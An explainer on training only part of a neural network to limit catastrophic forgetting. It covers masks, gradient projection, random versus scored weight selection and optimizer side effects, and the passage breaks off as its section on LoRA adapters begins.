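# Restricting weight updates to part of a large network: methods, costs and interference

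## What is a restricted weight update, and what problem does it address?

A restricted weight update is a training step that changes only part of a neural network. Its main purpose is to reduce forgetting, because a network tends to lose old abilities when it trains on something new. Updating fewer weights may also reduce memory use and traffic between machines. "Part of a network" can mean several things, and at least one natural way of choosing the part gives old abilities no protection.

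### Weights, gradients and training steps

A neural network takes in text or an image as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of adjustable numbers, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations, and the units that carry them are called neurons. Activations change with every input, but weights change only at training steps, so between steps an ordinary network uses the same weights for every input.

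A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network computes its output for an example. A loss function then measures the gap between that output and the desired one as a single number. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The optimizer then changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, multiplies each slope by a small fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Adam, the usual choice for large models, also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses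 them to scale the change.

*Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) writes out the slope within one layer for SGD. The change to the weight from input unit k to output unit j is proportional to the activation of k times the error signal at j, summed over the examples in the batch. If unit k has zero activation on an example, that example contributes nothing to the change in any weight leading out of k.

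*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the usual stages of training a language model. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a generally capable base model, developers fine-tune it on examples of following instructions, and reinforcement learning then improves its reasoning or fits it to human preferences. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on new data, and full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Ordinary training shuffles its data so that each batch looks roughly like the whole, whereas an online update trains on each piece of data as it arrives. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested online updates by giving a model 1,824 chunks of Wikipedia articles, each about a paragraph long, and taking a gradient step on each chunk immediately.

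### Catastrophic interference

Researchers noticed the forgetting problem long before language models existed. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment that made it famous, published by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the old sums correctly. In the human experiments that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, learning a second list of word pairs reduced people's memory of the first only gradually. Ratcliff found the same rapid forgetting in a range of other networks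 at about the same time. He and McCloskey and Cohen attributed it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalize from examples it has seen to new ones.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, made the diagnosis more precise, arguing that forgetting comes from overlap between the activation patterns that different inputs produce inside the network. A look-up table has no overlap, so it forgets nothing but cannot generalize, while a fully distributed network generalizes well but forgets badly. He proposed a compromise in which each input strongly activates a few units and barely activates the rest. He measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2,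 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.3.

To reduce the overlap, French added a training step that slightly raised the activations of the most active hidden units and lowered the rest, which is called sharpening. He trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and counted the training cycles it needed to recover one of the original eleven. Standard training needed 330 on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 and sharpening two cut it to 53, but with three it rose to 175, and with four there was no benefit. His explanation is that the slope for each weight is a product that includes the unit's activation, so when a unit's activation is near zero, the weights attached to it barely change. A new pattern therefore disturbs only the old patterns that share its strongly active units.

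That is already the reasoning behind most restricted updates. Its limits were also clear early on. French's review notes that sharpening worked only when there were not too many patterns to learn, and that sparse codes reduced the network's ability to generalize. It also reports McRae and Hetherington's more hopeful finding that, in highly regular domains, a network first trained on a random sample of the material no longer suffered catastrophic interference from later items. However, large language models still forget despite pretraining on an enormous scale.

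### What one training step does to another input

Suppose a network with weights θ takes a step on input B. Write L_A and L_B for the losses on inputs A and B, g_A and g_B for their gradients, and η for the learning rate. The step replaces θ with θ − η g_B, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the effect on A:

L_A(θ − η g_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) derives the same relation for whole tasks, with an error term of order η². The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer as a positive product, which means learning B also improves A, and interference as a negative one, which means learning B undoes some of A. A weight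 adds to the sum only if both gradients are non-zero there. Keeping the weights of A and B separate therefore removes both interference and transfer, which is why Riemer and colleagues object to methods that only try to reduce sharing.

The formula misses the case that matters most, when the network has already learned A completely. The loss on A is then at a minimum, so g_A is zero and the formula predicts no change whatever B does. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives the exact expression. The change in A's loss is the gradient term plus ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the total displacement of the weights and H is the curvature of A's loss, averaged between the old and new weights, counting points nearer the old weights more heavily. Harm to a fully learned task therefore comes entirely from the curvature term, which is very small at first and, where the curvature is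 roughly constant, grows with the square of the distance moved in directions that A depends on.

An example with three weights illustrates all of this. The output is the dot product of the weights with the input, and the two inputs are x_A = (1, 0, 1) and x_B = (0, 1, 1). The first weight affects only A's output, the second affects only B's, and the third affects both. All weights start at zero. We train on B alone, with target 1, half the squared error as the loss, and a learning rate of 0.25. The output is 0, so the error is −1 and the gradient is −1 times x_B, or (0, −1, −1). The step moves the weights to (0, 0.25, 0.25). B's output rises to 0.5, and A's output rises to 0.25 even though we trained only on B.

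Whether that hurts depends on what A's output should be:

- If A's target is 1, the dot product of the gradients is +1. The formula predicts that A's loss falls by 0.25, and it actually falls by 0.22.
- If the target is −1, the dot product is −1. The predicted rise is 0.25 and the real one 0.28.
- If the target is 0, the network already had A right and the formula predicts no change, yet the loss rises by 0.03. That is exactly Störk's curvature term.

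One way to restrict the step is to update only the weights that are active on B, the second and the third. This gives the same update as before, because the first weight's gradient was already zero. A stricter rule updates only the weight that B uses and A does not. A's output then stays at 0, but B's output reaches only 0.25, half the earlier gain, unless the learning rate is doubled.

| Weights the step on B may change | Learning rate | Weights afterwards | Output on B | Output on A |
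|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.25 | (0, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Those active on B | 0.25 | (0, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The one only B uses | 0.25 | (0, 0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| The one only B uses | 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

So the chosen weights must be specific to the new input, meaning that they are active on it but little used on the inputs worth protecting. Lin and colleagues found that, at scale too, training every memory slot used by a batch still caused forgetting, so they trained only the slots used far more on the new text than on ordinary text.

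### Coordinates, directions and modules

The stricter rule updates only chosen weights. It multiplies the step by a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight, here (0, 1, 0). Masks are easy to understand and implement, and they work well when somebody can say which individual weights belong to the new material.

A restriction to chosen directions lets every weight change, but only in certain combinations. In the three-weight network, subtracting the part of the plain step on B that lies along x_A leaves (−0.125, 0.25, 0.125). B's output rises to 0.375, which is three quarters of the unrestricted gain at the original learning rate, compared with half for the mask. A's output stays at exactly 0 because the change to the first weight, which B does not use, cancels the effect of the change to the third. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies the idea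 layer by layer. If the change ΔW to a weight matrix satisfies ΔWx = 0 for an old input x, the layer's output on x does not change.

The method needs a record of the old inputs, or at least of the directions they occupy, and it eventually runs out of free directions. In Störk's analysis, where the features are frozen and only a final linear layer trains, this happens once the number of tasks times the number of directions each task occupies reaches the number of features. Strict projection blocks helpful changes along with harmful ones.

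Engineers can also freeze the existing weights and train a small added module, called an adapter. Or they can build the network so that each input activates only a few of many modules, as in memory layers and mixtures of experts. These categories overlap. LoRA, the most popular adapter, represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so once merged into the model it also restricts the directions in which the weights can change. Freezing the old weights does not by itself protect old behaviour, because a new module that runs on every input can alter every output.

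### Sparse activations, sparse gradients, sparse updates

People describe all sorts of restricted updates as "sparse", and the word covers at least three separate facts about a network.

Activations are sparse when most neurons are inactive on a given input. In older networks, many activations were exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that current language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which give many values near zero but few that are exactly zero. They measured how many of the smallest activations they could set to zero before performance dropped by 1%, and found that the number was generally higher in larger models. The activations are therefore sparse for practical purposes, but a small activation still gives a small non-zero gradient.

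A gradient is sparse when it is zero for most weights. Sparse activations tend to make gradients sparse, but a batch sums the gradients of many tokens, and different tokens activate different units, so the total is less sparse than the gradient from a single token.

An update is sparse when it leaves most weights unchanged, which can happen even when the gradient is not sparse. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured language models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights during reinforcement learning. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same value in bf16, the 16-bit number format in which the models ran. This happened because bf16 rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A more precise copy of the weights accumulated these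 small changes, and some would later appear in the bf16 values. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that the unchanged weights were irrelevant to the task.

The mismatch can also run the other way, with weights moving even though their gradient is zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, causes this, as does momentum left over from earlier steps. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which features that the new task never activates receive no gradient and survive intact until weight decay makes them fade. In practice, Lin and colleagues found that switching from AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, to plain SGD reduced forgetting further for their sparse method but brought no similar benefit to full fine-tuning or LoRA. A mask therefore has to apply to the optimizer's final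 step, because masking only the gradient still lets weight decay and momentum change weights that are meant to stay fixed.

None of the three guarantees protection. Under the first-order formula, protection requires a dot product of zero, and *Distal Interference* (2024) notes that two vectors can be orthogonal without containing any zeros. Two sparse gradients can still interfere through a single shared weight.

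### Why specific weights are hard to find

In the three-weight network, one weight belonged to B by construction. The division is much less clear in large models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and people's names, depending on context. Changing the weights around that neuron to alter how the model handles dates is liable to affect how it handles city names too.

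The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. They gave a network five features and only two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, but the features seldom occur together, so the overlap causes little error. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues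 were cautious about extending these results to real networks, though they observed that neurons representing a single feature seem rare in large language models.

If that picture is right, a mask over individual weights can never separate tasks completely. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) now hold this view in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, although their own earlier work recommended finding the neurons relevant to a task and freezing the others. They argue that no partition of the weights can fully disentangle the features, and that narrow fine-tuning data makes matters worse because features that rarely occurred together in pretraining now do so constantly, and their directions start to merge. They are also promoting a competing method, which limits the drift of activations directly. Their argument rules out complete separation, but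 it doesn't show that masks are unhelpful.

Some evidence suggests that networks contain input-specific parts when these are defined as directions rather than single weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-weight language model into about 10,000 working parts, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. On average, the model needed about 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each token. Each part is generally spread over a whole matrix, so masking individual weights would not isolate it. The decomposition is rough, however. With only the parts marked as necessary switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly 8 to 12% of its pretraining.

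Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand a part of the model that responded to the first character of emoticons, so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a LoRA trained on 947 examples, with a penalty on changes to other outputs, achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, the LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but text in general more. The researchers had chosen this case because it looked favourable for a hand edit. Even so, knowing which part to edit evidently gave no advantage over ordinary training with enough data and the penalty.

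How much the overlap itself matters for forgetting is unsettled. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) treats it as an open question whether overlapping features are inherently more fragile than separate ones. In the model of Masip and colleagues, sharing a feature does little harm if both tasks use it in the same way, and the most harm if they use it in opposite ways.

### Measuring learning and forgetting together

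Any method can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. The third row of the three-weight table looks excellent on A but has only half of B's gain. A larger learning rate recovers the other half without making A worse, which a comparison at equal learning rates would not have shown. One pair of scores from one training run therefore gives very little information about a method.

The better practice is to train many models with different settings and plot each as a point, with performance on the new task on one axis and on old tasks on the other. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, did this with dozens of models for each method they compared. The models on the outer edge of the plot form the Pareto frontier, where learning more of the new task means forgetting more of the old ones. One method beats another if its frontier lies further out, so that it forgets less at the same level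 of learning. Lin and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for full fine-tuning, LoRA and their own method. They varied the learning rate for all three, as well as the size and scaling of the adapter for LoRA and the number of trainable slots (from 25 to 1,000) for their own method. A method tested over too narrow a range of settings will look worse than it is.

The vertical axis also has a weakness, because nobody can test everything a large model could do before the update. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their language models on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, which they called proxies for the skills that training should preserve. An ability that no benchmark covers can be lost without changing the curve. A fall in score can also overstate the loss. In the early literature, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured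 "savings", or how quickly a network relearns what it seems to have lost. French's review reports that networks that had apparently forgotten everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work found cases where they could not.

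## How do methods choose which existing weights to change?

Masked fine-tuning, the most literal form of restricted update, trains only some of a model's existing weights and adds no new ones. Researchers have proposed many scores for choosing those weights, and two families of methods choose from opposite ends of much the same ranking. Researchers report good results with both families, and also with methods that choose weights at random, which suggests that much of the protection against interference comes simply from freezing most of the network.

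### Scoring, masking and updating

Masked fine-tuning starts with a scoring pass. The model processes a sample of data, usually without any training, and each weight receives a score for its importance. The method then ranks the weights, picks a fixed share from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and records the choice in a mask m. After that, training is ordinary except for one multiplication. With g for the gradient and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, each SGD step is

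θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

Methods that rank weights can do so across the whole network or within each layer. A global ranking can put most of the trainable weights into a few layers. Most methods fix the mask of trainable weights before training, though some recompute it during training. The backward pass still has to run through the frozen weights, so a mask alone may save little compute.

Most methods build on one of four scores for a weight θᵢ, where N is the number of examples in the sample:

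- Gradient magnitude: (1/N) Σₙ |∂L(xₙ)/∂θᵢ|. This estimates how fast the loss would change if the weight moved. Some methods average the slopes first and take the absolute value afterwards, so examples that pull the weight in opposite directions cancel out.
- Fisher information: Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ E[(∂ log p(y|xₙ)/∂θᵢ)²], where the expectation E runs over answers y sampled from the model itself. It needs no correct answers.
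- Size of change in a trial run: |θᵢ(after) − θᵢ(before)|. This requires fine-tuning the model once just to find the mask. The same subtraction, made after training, shows which weights reinforcement learning has changed.
- Weight magnitude: |θᵢ|. This needs no data at all.

A weight's Fisher information, Fᵢ, measures how strongly the weight affects the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. If only that weight changes, by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is about ½Fᵢδ². Gradient magnitude can't measure this effect for an ability the model has fully learned, because the gradient is then zero. In the three-weight network, A's output still depends on the first and third weights at that point, so a score based on how the output responds to weight changes would be nonzero for both.

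Several older methods introduced these ideas. PackNet (2018) trains a network on one task, removes the smallest weights, retrains the rest and freezes them, then uses the removed weights for the next task. Diff pruning (2021) learns a sparse list of differences to add to the pretrained weights. FISH Mask (2021) trains the weights with the highest Fisher information on the new task. Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning (2022) fine-tunes all the weights, identifies those that changed most, resets the model to its starting point and trains only those weights. In *GaLLoP*, Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025) object that diff pruning and the lottery-ticket method both include a full fine-tuning phase, which defeats the purpose of training sparsely. This objection is fair if the purpose is to save compute, but less so if it is to prevent forgetting. Skill grafting (Panigrahi and colleagues,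 2023) starts with a fine-tuned model and looks for a small set of weights whose new values give the original model the skill when copied back into it.

### Important to the new task, or unimportant to the old ones

FISH Mask and similar methods train only a small number of weights, choosing those to which the new task's loss is most sensitive. Because these weights may matter just as much to everything else the network does, a second group of methods trains the weights that matter least to existing abilities, though these may also be less useful for the new task.

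The two approaches can be opposites. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, introduced TaLoS, which trains the weights with the lowest Fisher information and freezes the other 90 to 99%. TaLoS computes this score on the new task's own data, as FISH Mask does, but FISH Mask trains the highest-scoring weights. Training the lowest-scoring weights seems counterintuitive, because in the three-weight network TaLoS would select the first weight, which B does not use, and the model would learn nothing.

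In large pretrained models, weights with little influence on one task tend to have little influence on others, and TaLoS relies on this. Iurada and colleagues tested it by deleting the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on one task, which preserved accuracy on the other tasks. The weights TaLoS selects still have some influence, so a large number of them can learn a task together. Iurada and colleagues acknowledge an unavoidable trade-off, since weights with exactly zero influence would guarantee no interference but would also be unable to learn the task.

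They also compared TaLoS with LoTA, which trains the weights most important to the task. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model and subtracted the original weights to get the changes. They then added the changes for all the tasks to a single model and measured its accuracy as a percentage of the separate copies' accuracy. With their smallest image model, TaLoS kept 90.7% and LoTA 74.4%. The gap was much narrower with the largest image model (95.2% against 91.7%) and with the language model T5-Large (90.6% against 88.1%). This is good evidence that changes to low-sensitivity weights interfere less with each other. But combining separately learned changes is a different problem from training on one task after another, and the baselines did not include training randomly chosen weights.

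*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2025) scores whole rows of weights. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which expands its input into many intermediate activations and then projects them back down. LoKI estimates how much each row of the down-projection matrix contributes to the model's answers by scaling the row's output up from zero in seven steps and averaging the gradient across them. It does this using 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. It then trains the lowest-scoring rows, choosing the same number in every layer.

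Wang and colleagues used LoKI to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to call software tools, training 30% of the rows. The model scored 58.9% on a tool-use benchmark and lost 1.2% on average across six general benchmarks. A publicly released LoRA model trained on the same data scored 58.3% and lost 16.1%. LoKI trained about 563 million weights and the LoRA adapter only 42 million, so the number of trainable weights does not determine forgetting by itself. However, the comparison covers only one model per method, and other people trained the LoRA model with their own settings.

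The ablation, in which Wang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, is more informative. They trained 10% of the rows in a smaller model on a search-ranking task:

| Which rows trained | Average loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring, equal number per layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest-scoring across the whole network | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring across the whole network | 39.0% |

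Spreading the trainable rows evenly over the layers reduced the loss by about 22 percentage points, while choosing from the bottom of the global ranking instead of the top reduced it by about 9. Choosing the same number of rows at random from each layer might have done nearly as well as LoKI, but the ablation doesn't include this comparison. The results are also noisy. On this task, training more rows led to less forgetting, with a loss of only 0.5% at 30% of rows. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the learning rates. The network also uses the low-scoring rows, since setting the lowest-scoring 1% to zero in the 8B model reduced general performance by 11%, compared with 37% for the highest-scoring 1%.

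GaLLoP, a method by Choudhary and colleagues, pursues both aims at once. It scores each weight by |gᵢ| / (|θᵢ| + ε), where gᵢ is the weight's gradient on the new task, θᵢ is its pretrained value, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then trains the highest-scoring weights, which tend to have large gradients and small pretrained values. In a preliminary experiment with Gemma 2B, training only the smallest weights gave roughly 50 to 70% accuracy on the training task and 30 to 40% on seven related tasks. Training only the largest weights left both accuracies at 3 to 4%, no better than the original model. Some of this difference may come from the number format, since bf16 rounds away small changes to large weights.

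Choudhary and colleagues report no forgetting with GaLLoP. This means very little for Gemma 2B, because the original model scored close to zero on the tests and so had almost no accuracy to lose. The result for Llama 3 8B is more meaningful, since competing methods reduced that model's accuracy. However, all the tests were commonsense reasoning questions similar to the training data, so they would not have detected damage to other abilities, such as programming or translation.

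Core-parameter isolation explicitly divides the weights between tasks. In *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, Wang, Liang and Peng (2025) fine-tune the model separately on each task and treat the weights that change most as that task's core. They group tasks whose cores overlap, copy each task's core values into a shared model and blend the remaining weights. Finally, they train the shared model briefly on mixed data, with the cores of earlier tasks frozen.

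### Random masks as a control

If opposite rules both allow a model to learn, perhaps almost any set of weights would do. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested this by choosing the trainable weights at random, within the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Earlier work had treated random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang found that they matched LoRA and full fine-tuning on a range of language tasks, provided that the learning rate was high enough. Here are their results for Llama 2 7B on classifying the sentiment of film reviews:

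| Share of weights trained | Best learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 95.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 95.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95.5% |

The best learning rate is almost exactly inversely proportional to the share of weights trained, roughly as the first-order formula predicts. An SGD step reduces the loss by about the learning rate η times the sum of the squared slopes over the trained weights. If only a random thousandth of the weights are trained, that sum is about a thousand times smaller, so η has to be about a thousand times larger to compensate. The other tasks show the same trend, but less exactly.

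Training stays stable at these learning rates, which would normally make it diverge, because masking also reduces the curvature of the loss along the remaining directions. For linear regression, Xu and Zhang prove that the curvature concentrates around its original value multiplied by the share of weights trained. They also found that sparser masks lead to solutions farther from the starting weights, so the few trainable weights move further in total than all the weights do in full fine-tuning.

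Most of Xu and Zhang's experiments used only 1,000 training examples. With the full training set of a reading-comprehension task, a 1.3-billion-weight model reached 81.2% with full fine-tuning, 80.1% when training only 0.1% of its weights and 72.2% when training 0.001%. Choosing whole columns of a matrix worked less well than choosing scattered weights. The main limitation is that Xu and Zhang measured accuracy on the new task but not forgetting. Moving fewer weights further could be worse for old abilities, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

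Half Fine-Tuning, which Hui and colleagues published in 2025, applies a similarly crude choice to forgetting: it trains half the weights and freezes the other half without any importance score. The best test of what a score adds comes from Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, who compared their own mask with random ones of the same size. They score the weight from unit j to unit i as

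Sᵢⱼ = ‖Jᵢ‖ · |Wᵢⱼ| · |hⱼ|

where hⱼ is the activation entering the weight, Wᵢⱼ is the weight itself, and ‖Jᵢ‖ measures how strongly the network's final output responds to unit i. To first order, the product is the distance the output would move if the weight changed by its own size. Model-Dowser freezes the high scorers and trains the rest. It doesn't need the original training data, because the model generates 64 prompts of its own from random tokens. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with one computed from real text queries.

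Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned NVILA-Lite 2B, a model that takes images and text, to classify unusual pictures of objects. Before fine-tuning, its average score on six older benchmarks was 62.3.

| Share of weights trained | Old tasks, random mask | Old tasks, scored mask | New task, random mask | New task, scored mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
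| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Full fine-tuning scored 13.8 on the old tasks and 92.3 on the new one. Training a random tenth of the weights avoided most of the damage to the old tasks, and choosing the weights by score instead added only about two more points. That gain grew to eight to ten points when half or three quarters of the weights were trainable. Networks trained with random and scored masks learned the new task equally well, so the comparison between them is fair.

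The comparison is less fair to full fine-tuning, because every run used the same learning rate and full fine-tuning ended slightly higher on the new task than the 10% masks did. A full run with a lower learning rate, or one that stopped at 90.7 on the new task, might have forgotten much less, and would show how much the mask contributes. It's also unclear whether a very sparse random mask would still protect old abilities at the high learning rates that Xu and Zhang needed.

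*SliceFine* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why random masks learn so well. It argues that if the directions useful for a task are spread evenly enough over the weights, a random subset overlaps with them as much on average as any other subset of the same size. That fits the new-task columns above, where the choice of weights made almost no difference. The old-task columns suggest that sensitivity is spread less evenly, so the choice of weights affects forgetting more than learning.

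Random masks do not learn as well as scored ones in every study. *GEM* (2025) reports better new-task accuracy for its own scored mask than for random or top-gradient masks when all three train 0.1% of the weights. But GEM also gives some layers more trainable weights than others, while the random and top-gradient masks gave every layer the same number. With a uniform allocation, GEM's accuracy on one sentiment task fell from 89.5% to 85.3%, so some of its advantage comes from how it divides the trainable weights between layers. LoKI, by contrast, benefited from an equal division, although the benefit was in preserving old abilities.

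### Sending each example to its own subnetwork

Each mask described so far applies to a whole task. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a mask for each training example. Its method, CiMEO, has six masks, one for each category in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that divides cognitive tasks into memory, understanding, application, analysis, evaluation and creation.

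A language model sorts a large collection of instructions into the six categories by answering a multiple-choice question about each one. For each category, Jiang and colleagues then average the gradient magnitudes over a sample of its instructions and select the p% of entries in each weight matrix with the largest averages. These entries form the category's mask. During fine-tuning, a frozen classifier assigns each new example to a category, and the optimizer updates only the weights in that category's mask and stores running averages only for them.

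The method computes gradients of the loss −log p(y|x), where x is the instruction presented as a classification question and y is the correct category. The "creation" mask therefore contains the weights that most affect whether the model labels an instruction as creation. The weights it uses to write a story could be quite different. Using the loss on the answer to the instruction would have been a more direct way to find them.

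Jiang and colleagues report that every pair of masks overlaps by less than 0.002%, and they take this as evidence that pretrained models already separate these kinds of thinking. But they state neither p nor what the overlap is a percentage of, and without those numbers the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose that two masks each select a share p of the weights at random. On average they will have a share p² of all the weights in common:

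- If p is 0.1%, chance gives an overlap of 0.0001% of all weights, so the reported ceiling is 20 times higher than chance.
- If p is about 0.45%, chance gives 0.002%, the same as the reported ceiling.
- If p is 1%, chance gives 0.01%, so the masks overlap at most a fifth as much as random ones.

If the overlap is instead a percentage of one mask, the overlap expected by chance is p, and 0.002% would be far below that for any mask of a normal size. This would be surprising, because all six masks come from the same kind of multiple-choice question, and some weights should matter for answering it whatever the correct category is. In any case, small masks overlap very little even when they are chosen at random.

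Jiang and colleagues tested CiMEO by fine-tuning a Qwen3 base model of 1.5 billion weights on 1.4 million instructions and measuring its performance on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics and exam questions. CiMEO raised the average score from 26.9 to 38.9, while full fine-tuning reduced it to 24.2 and LoRA raised it to 27.8. The closest competitor, a LoRA variant, reached 38.2. Almost half of CiMEO's gain came from CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark on which the original model scored 0.02%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, and the original model scored 58% on a similar exam, so it was probably giving its answers in a form that the grader did not accept. Much of the gain on CMMLU may therefore come from learning the answer format. Without this benchmark, CiMEO still has the highest average, but its lead over the original model shrinks from 12 points to about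 8.

Jiang and colleagues also tried random masks, which averaged 26.0, and masks of the weights with the smallest gradients, which averaged 27.4. They conclude that large gradients identify the right subnetworks. However, every method used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate Xu and Zhang found for random masks covering 0.1% of the weights. Both variants ended close to the original model's score, with little forgetting on some benchmarks and little learning, which is consistent with their having barely trained. Using the same learning rate also favours large gradients. Adam moves each trainable weight by roughly the same distance whatever the size of its gradient, so to first order the loss falls by the learning rate times the sum of the gradient magnitudes in the mask, and the mask with the largest gradients always learns fastest. The control masks would need separately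 tuned learning rates to show whether the weights with large gradients are actually better.

### Momentum and weight decay under a changing mask

Leftover momentum can move a masked weight when the mask changes between steps, as it does in CiMEO. Adam usually updates its running average of a weight's gradients as

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

and moves the weight in proportion to mₜ (here m is the average, not the mask). Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient for some time and the mask then excludes it. Its new gradients are all zero, but the average falls by only a tenth at each step. The weight therefore moves by 0.9 of a normal step, then 0.81, then 0.73, and so on. The total approaches nine full steps, all of them in a direction that suited the previous examples. If the mask changes every ten steps, almost six of those nine steps happen before the next change.

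Adam can also take oversized steps when a weight starts receiving gradients again after a long gap. It divides each step by the square root of a second running average, of squared gradients, which typically keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. After 10,000 steps without a gradient, both averages are practically zero. If the gradient then returns at its old size, the first average recovers faster than the square root of the second, so the first step is about three times the normal size and later steps grow to more than six times normal before they shrink again. A rarely used subnetwork could therefore receive its largest changes when it comes back into use.

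Weight decay can shrink weights that a mask is meant to freeze, and it shrinks them more at higher learning rates. In AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, often 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which suits full fine-tuning, 1,000 steps shrink a frozen weight by only 0.001%. At 0.01, the best rate for a random mask that trains 0.01% of the weights, they shrink it by almost 10%. Sparse masks need high learning rates, so this shrinkage is a far more serious problem for them, even if the mask never changes.

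Xu and Zhang's own method avoids this leak by storing the trainable changes in a separate sparse matrix, which the model adds to the unchanged original weights. Weight decay then shrinks the changes towards zero, which moves the trained weights back towards their pretrained values. CiMEO stores averages only for the selected weights, so the others have no momentum.

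## How much can a low-rank adapter learn, and what does it disturb?

LoRA freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small addition to them. With enough rank, it learns about as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of typical size, and in reinforcement learning even rank 1 seems to be enough. It is less clear that LoRA protects old abilities as well as its reputation suggests. An adapter with few trained parameters still changes every entry of a weight matrix, and full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate may cause less forgetting than LoRA does.

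### How LoRA works

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

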